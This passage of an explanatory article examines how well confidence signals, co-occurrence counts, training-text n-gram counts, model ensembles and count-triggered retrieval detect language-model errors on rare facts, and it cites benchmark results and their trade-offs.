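The loss is greater on rare facts because more of the answers are wrong to begin with. The table below repeats the calculation with two bell curves of equal width, which give nearly the same results as the paper when 25% of answers are wrong. In each case, the threshold rises until only 5% of all questions get a wrong answer.

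| AUROC | Right answers lost if 25% of answers were wrong | Right answers lost if 80% were wrong | Wrong among remaining answers if 80% were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 77% | 53% |
| 0.85 | 27% | 53% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 7% | 21% | 24% |

Yona and colleagues report that published AUROCs for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. For example, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, and GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. Higher scores are possible, since Wang and Stengel-Eskin reached 0.88 on TriviaQA by combining two signals. But many of these tests mix easy and hard questions, which can raise the AUROC, so the figure for rare facts alone may be lower. At worst, the signals can fail, as they did when Ravikumar tried to filter out non-existent products.

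### The trade-off in actual models

Yona and colleagues also looked for the trade-off in existing models, using results from *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 short factual questions. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) built it at Google from OpenAI's SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions. GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50% on the original set, according to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). One SimpleQA question is how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 basketball season.

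Haas and colleagues removed questions on which sources disagreed, as well as near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. When choosing among similar questions, they favoured those that three leading models had all answered wrongly. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) also favours difficult questions in its test of recall without web search. Selecting questions this way can make models look more overconfident than they are, as with AA-Omniscience.

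SimpleQA Verified scores models by the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers among all questions, and right answers among the questions attempted. With *c* right answers, *i* wrong answers and *N* questions, this simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{N + c + i}$$

In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 55.6 out of 100, ahead of GPT-5. The score is a poor measure of how often a model gives its users wrong answers. A model that gets 55 of 100 questions right and 45 wrong scores 55.0, while one that gets 40 right, gets 5 wrong and declines the rest scores 55.2.

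In the results Yona and colleagues plotted, most leading models answered nearly every question and made many errors. The models that made fewer errors declined far more questions and got fewer right. No model combined high accuracy with few errors, which Yona and colleagues take as evidence that current models can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to do so. This evidence is weak, because answering everything shows only that a model's threshold for answering is low. Its confidence might separate right answers from wrong ones well if its developer chose to use it.

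Kalai and colleagues are more optimistic. They point out that errors are not inevitable, because a model can always decline to answer, and they blame grading that rewards guessing. Yona and colleagues accept that a model could avoid all errors by declining enough questions. The two groups disagree about how many right answers the model would lose by doing so, which depends on how well it can recognise the facts it lacks.

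Scores for 2026 models on AA-Omniscience suggest that models can make fewer errors while losing fewer right answers than the simulation implies. The published index and hallucination rate imply that GPT-6 Astra answered about 63% of questions correctly and 19% wrongly, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol answered about 59% correctly and 38% wrongly. OpenAI halved the errors without losing right answers. If it had achieved the same reduction only by raising Sol's threshold, using a signal with an AUROC of 0.71, right answers would have fallen to about 46%. But Astra may also have stored more facts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better discrimination.

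Gemini 4 Carbon, which leads the newer version of the benchmark with 59% right and 5% wrong, comes close to the combination that Yona and colleagues found missing in 2025, though on different questions. How well it discriminates depends on how many of the 36% of questions it did not attempt it would have got right. If it would have got a tenth of them right, its decisions about when to answer have an AUROC of about 0.90, compared with 0.77 if it would have got half right. To find out, researchers would have to make the model answer every question.

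### Expressing uncertainty instead of declining

Yona and colleagues propose that models should give uncertain answers with a suitable hedge instead of withholding them. Their goal, which they call faithful uncertainty, is for the wording of an answer to match how consistently the model would give it. They measure the model's confidence in an answer by sampling more answers and taking the share that do not contradict it. Another model then estimates, from the wording alone, how likely a reader would think the answer is to be true. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap between this estimate and the model's confidence.

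In the earlier example of the Norwegian organist, eight of the ten samples contradict the answer "1851", so the confidence is 0.2. A reader might take "He was born in 1851" as 95% certain, which gives a faithfulness score of 0.25. The reader might take "Possibly around 1851, but I'm not sure" as 30% certain, which gives a score of 0.90. When researchers average the scores evenly over all levels of confidence, a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence scores 0.5. Current leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7, so they could improve a lot.

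This goal is easier to reach than perfect discrimination because the model only has to report something about itself. However, it doesn't address confident errors. If all ten samples call Tj Singh an actor, answering "actor" without hedging is perfectly faithful but still wrong. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them. They could be a substantial share of errors, since a quarter of Qwen3-14B's false claims were rarely contradicted by other samples.

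Training a model to hedge on a fixed set of examples may teach it to reply "I don't know" about facts it has stored, or to sound certain about facts it hasn't. The model might also learn to hedge whenever a question names an obscure entity, regardless of whether it knows the particular fact. Its hedges could then match its average accuracy on obscure entities while being no more informative than page views.

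Yona and colleagues say that hedging removes the trade-off between avoiding errors and keeping useful answers, but this depends on what the user can do with a hedged answer. A researcher can treat "possibly 1851" as a lead and look it up. An automated system that has to enter a year in a database must accept or reject the answer, so it still faces the trade-off.

### Adding counts of how often the answer appears with the subject

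The alternative is to look outside the model for a better way to separate right answers from wrong ones. Ni and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer is right, given its token probability and one or more measures of popularity. They trained it on half of their questions about films, songs and basketball players and tested it on the other half.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from recalibrating token probability rather than from adding information about popularity. Raw token probability had an average ECE of 0.356, and isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method, lowered this to 0.038. The network reached 0.052 with token probability alone and 0.050 with co-occurrence added.

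Recalibration of this kind never places a less confident answer above a more confident one, so it barely changes their ranking and left the AUROC at 0.84. Adding the co-occurrence of the question's entity and the model's answer in Wikipedia raised the AUROC to 0.877. In the bell-curve calculation with 80% wrong answers, this would reduce the loss of right answers from 55% to 46%, which is useful but far from solving the problem.

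The gain also varied widely between subjects. The table shows the share of answers that each method correctly classed as right or wrong, averaged over the models:

| Information used | Film directors | Song performers | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 82% | 81% | 69% |
| With the subject's popularity | 83% | 82% | 69% |
| With co-occurrence | 90% | 88% | 70% |
| With the model's own estimate of co-occurrence | 83% | 83% | 69% |

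The subject's popularity is the easiest measure for a user to look up, but it added almost nothing to the signals. Co-occurrence, or how often articles mention the subject and the answer together, helped a lot with films and songs. It hardly helped at all with players' birthplaces, because few articles mention the player and the city together even when the answer is right. Having the model estimate co-occurrence removes the need for outside data but loses most of the benefit.

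The network also has to work on questions unlike those in its training set. When Ni and colleagues trained it on one of the three subjects and tested it on another, co-occurrence raised the AUROC only from 0.828 to 0.845 and slightly worsened the ECE, from 0.137 to 0.147. The AUROC gain was larger, from 0.830 to 0.861, when they kept the same questions and switched to a different model.

All of these models date from before 2025, and co-occurrence helped the most accurate one, ChatGPT, the least. On film questions, it raised the share of correctly classified answers by 7 to 12 percentage points for the five open models but by less than 2 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT got 94% of these questions right. When it named the wrong director, that director typically appeared with the film in two articles, compared with one or none for the other models. If newer models also make mostly plausible errors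 like these, co-occurrence may help them less.

Counting articles that mention both a film and a director is also partly a crude way of checking the answer, because such an article will often state that the director made the film. A user who can search Wikipedia for both names could read the article instead. For facts that Wikipedia doesn't cover, the count will often be zero for right and wrong answers alike. Ni and colleagues combined co-occurrence only with token probability, so it is unclear how much co-occurrence would add to sample agreement, which, unlike token probability, is a true black-box signal.

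### Counting word sequences in the training text

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested a simpler count that does not require identifying any entities. They counted how often sequences of one to five tokens from each question and answer occur in RedPajama, a public training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. The models they tested, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, were trained on that same corpus.

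Counts of the question's word sequences were a weak warning signal on their own, with an AUROC of about 0.6 on questions that the larger model had to answer from memory. The team also trained simple classifiers to separate right from wrong answers, using equal numbers of each. On TriviaQA, the best classifier was 77.6% accurate using only the answer's token probability. Adding the counts and the question's token probability raised the best accuracy to 78.1%.

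On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the accuracy of a small decision tree rose from 59% to 73%. Part of this gain came because the counts helped the tree spot a formatting fault, which a one-line rule could also do. The model sometimes wrote "Q:" instead of an answer, as if starting a new question. The 59% tree was also a poor baseline, since a single cut-off on token probability reached 64%. Results varied by several points between runs.

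Long word sequences are a poor guide to whether a fact was in the training text. In NQ-Open, 44% of the five-token sequences in the questions never occur in the corpus. Even ordinary phrases can be missing, such as "asked king to send him" in one of the question sets. A count of zero may therefore reflect unusual wording even when the fact is common. Checking whether two entities appear together, as Ni and colleagues did, is closer to what a user wants to find out.

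### Asking other models

Consulting a second model works best when the two models make different mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 40% of a set of questions correctly, independently of each other. If their wrong answers are spread evenly over 24 birth years, they give the same wrong answer only 1.5% of the time and both give the right one 16% of the time. When they agree, they are right 91% of the time. But if the questions are about birthplaces and both models default to Chicago whenever they lack the right answer, they agree on a wrong answer 36% of the time. Their shared answer is then right only 31% of the time, compared with 40% for either model alone, so agreement is a reason for less confidence.

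Actual models fall somewhere between these cases. In Tan and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 70B shared only about a tenth of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors, which suggests that another company's model can expose many repeated errors. But all six models in Ni and colleagues' study favoured better-known cities when they got a player's birthplace wrong.

Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, tested teams drawn from 15 open models with 6 to 141 billion parameters. They divided about 40 samples per question evenly among a team's members, took the most common answer, and used the semantic entropy of all the samples as the confidence signal. They compared this with drawing all the samples from a single member.

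The best teams combined strong models of similar ability. Among 586 such teams, the AUROC was on average 5.6% higher than that of the median member, but only 1.8% higher than that of the best member. If the best member had an AUROC of 0.80, the team would reach about 0.815. Most of the benefit therefore comes from not having to know in advance which model is best. Of these teams, 92% beat their best member, compared with 68% of teams chosen only for similar ability, which included weak teams, because weak models often disagreed with right answers.

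Strong models gained more than weak ones from being combined with other models. Till and colleagues suggest that a strong model tends to repeat its errors, so detecting them requires comparing its answers with another model's rather than sampling it again. They also cite Goel and colleagues' work indicating that stronger models make more similar mistakes to one another, which could limit the benefit for newer models.

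None of the tests focused on rare facts; they used multiple-choice and mathematics questions. Till and colleagues acknowledge that niche topics pose a particular danger, because the one model with the right answer can lose the vote. If one of three models correctly identifies Singh as a visual effects artist and the other two call him an actor, "actor" wins. If the other two gave scattered guesses instead, the right answer would win, but the high entropy would make it look doubtful.

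### Looking up rare facts

A system with a search tool can use rarity to decide when to search, rather than to adjust confidence. Mallen and colleagues proposed an early version in 2022 that retrieves a document only when the subject of a question falls below a popularity threshold. The model answers questions about famous subjects from memory, which saves time and avoids the risk of being misled by an irrelevant document. However, this method cannot detect a rarely mentioned link between two famous subjects.

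Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, address this by checking the answer as well as the question. Their system uses counts from the 4 trillion tokens on which OLMo-2 was trained, and works in two stages:

1. Before the model answers, the system counts how often each entity in the question appears in the training text. If the average is below 1,000, it searches Wikipedia and gives the model the results.
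2. After each sentence, a small model extracts the claims as triples of subject, relation and answer. If the two entities in any claim never appear within the same 1,000 tokens of training text, the system searches for the subject and relation, and the model rewrites the sentence.

In one example, a model wrongly named Mario Camerini as the director of a film. An earlier method based on the model's internal signals showed little uncertainty about the name. Min and colleagues' system caught the error because the film and Camerini never appear together in the training text.

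Researchers tested the system on 1,000 questions from each of two sets, 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Without searching, OLMo-2 with 13 billion parameters gave exactly the right answer to 28.5% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions. The best competing method raised this to 29.7%, and the new system raised it to 41.7%. The same counts also helped models whose training data are private. GPT-5-chat's scores rose by 8.7 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 5.5 points on HotpotQA.

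These gains are large, but they measure the quality of the system's answers, so they don't show that the counts are a better confidence signal. The competing methods also differ in what they search for. One searched after every sentence, using that sentence as the query, and with it OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters scored 14.5% on HotpotQA, compared with 22.6% without any search. This suggests that poor searches can make answers worse, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the right moment to search.

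A count of zero can reveal an invented connection, but a positive count is much less informative, because two entities may appear together for many reasons other than the relation in question. GPT-4's claim that Balliol is the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford, would almost certainly pass the check, because plenty of text mentions both colleges. The first stage would probably not help either, since Trinity is well known. The system is therefore least likely to catch familiar wrong answers, which are also among the errors that models tend to repeat.

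### Access and cost

The remedies require different levels of access, and someone who can only send questions to a commercial model cannot use several of them.

| Remedy | What it requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging that matches confidence | A developer who trains the model for it, or a user who draws samples and adds the hedge | Repeated samples for each answer |
| Recalibration | A confidence score and checked answers to similar questions | Checking the answers |
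| Co-occurrence estimator (Ni and colleagues) | Token probabilities, checked answers and a searchable copy of Wikipedia | One count per answer, after training a small network |
| Word-sequence counts | Token probabilities and the training text or a substitute | Indexing more than a trillion tokens |
| Other models | Ordinary access to several models | About 40 samples per question in the published tests |
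| Search triggered by counts (Min and colleagues) | An index of a large public corpus and a collection of documents to search | Millisecond counts, plus searches and rewritten sentences |

A user can consult other models, or add hedges after drawing samples, without checked answers or outside text. Using a team of models can also cost less than drawing every sample from the strongest one, because some of the models are cheaper. The counting index for Min and colleagues' system is available through a public interface, and running it privately mainly requires disk space and ordinary processors.

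The counts become less useful in professional fields with little public text. If a law firm asks about obscure district court rulings, many true claims will link entities that never appear together in a public corpus, so the system will search after almost every sentence. The firm might as well search every time, and it would need a collection that contains the rulings to search.
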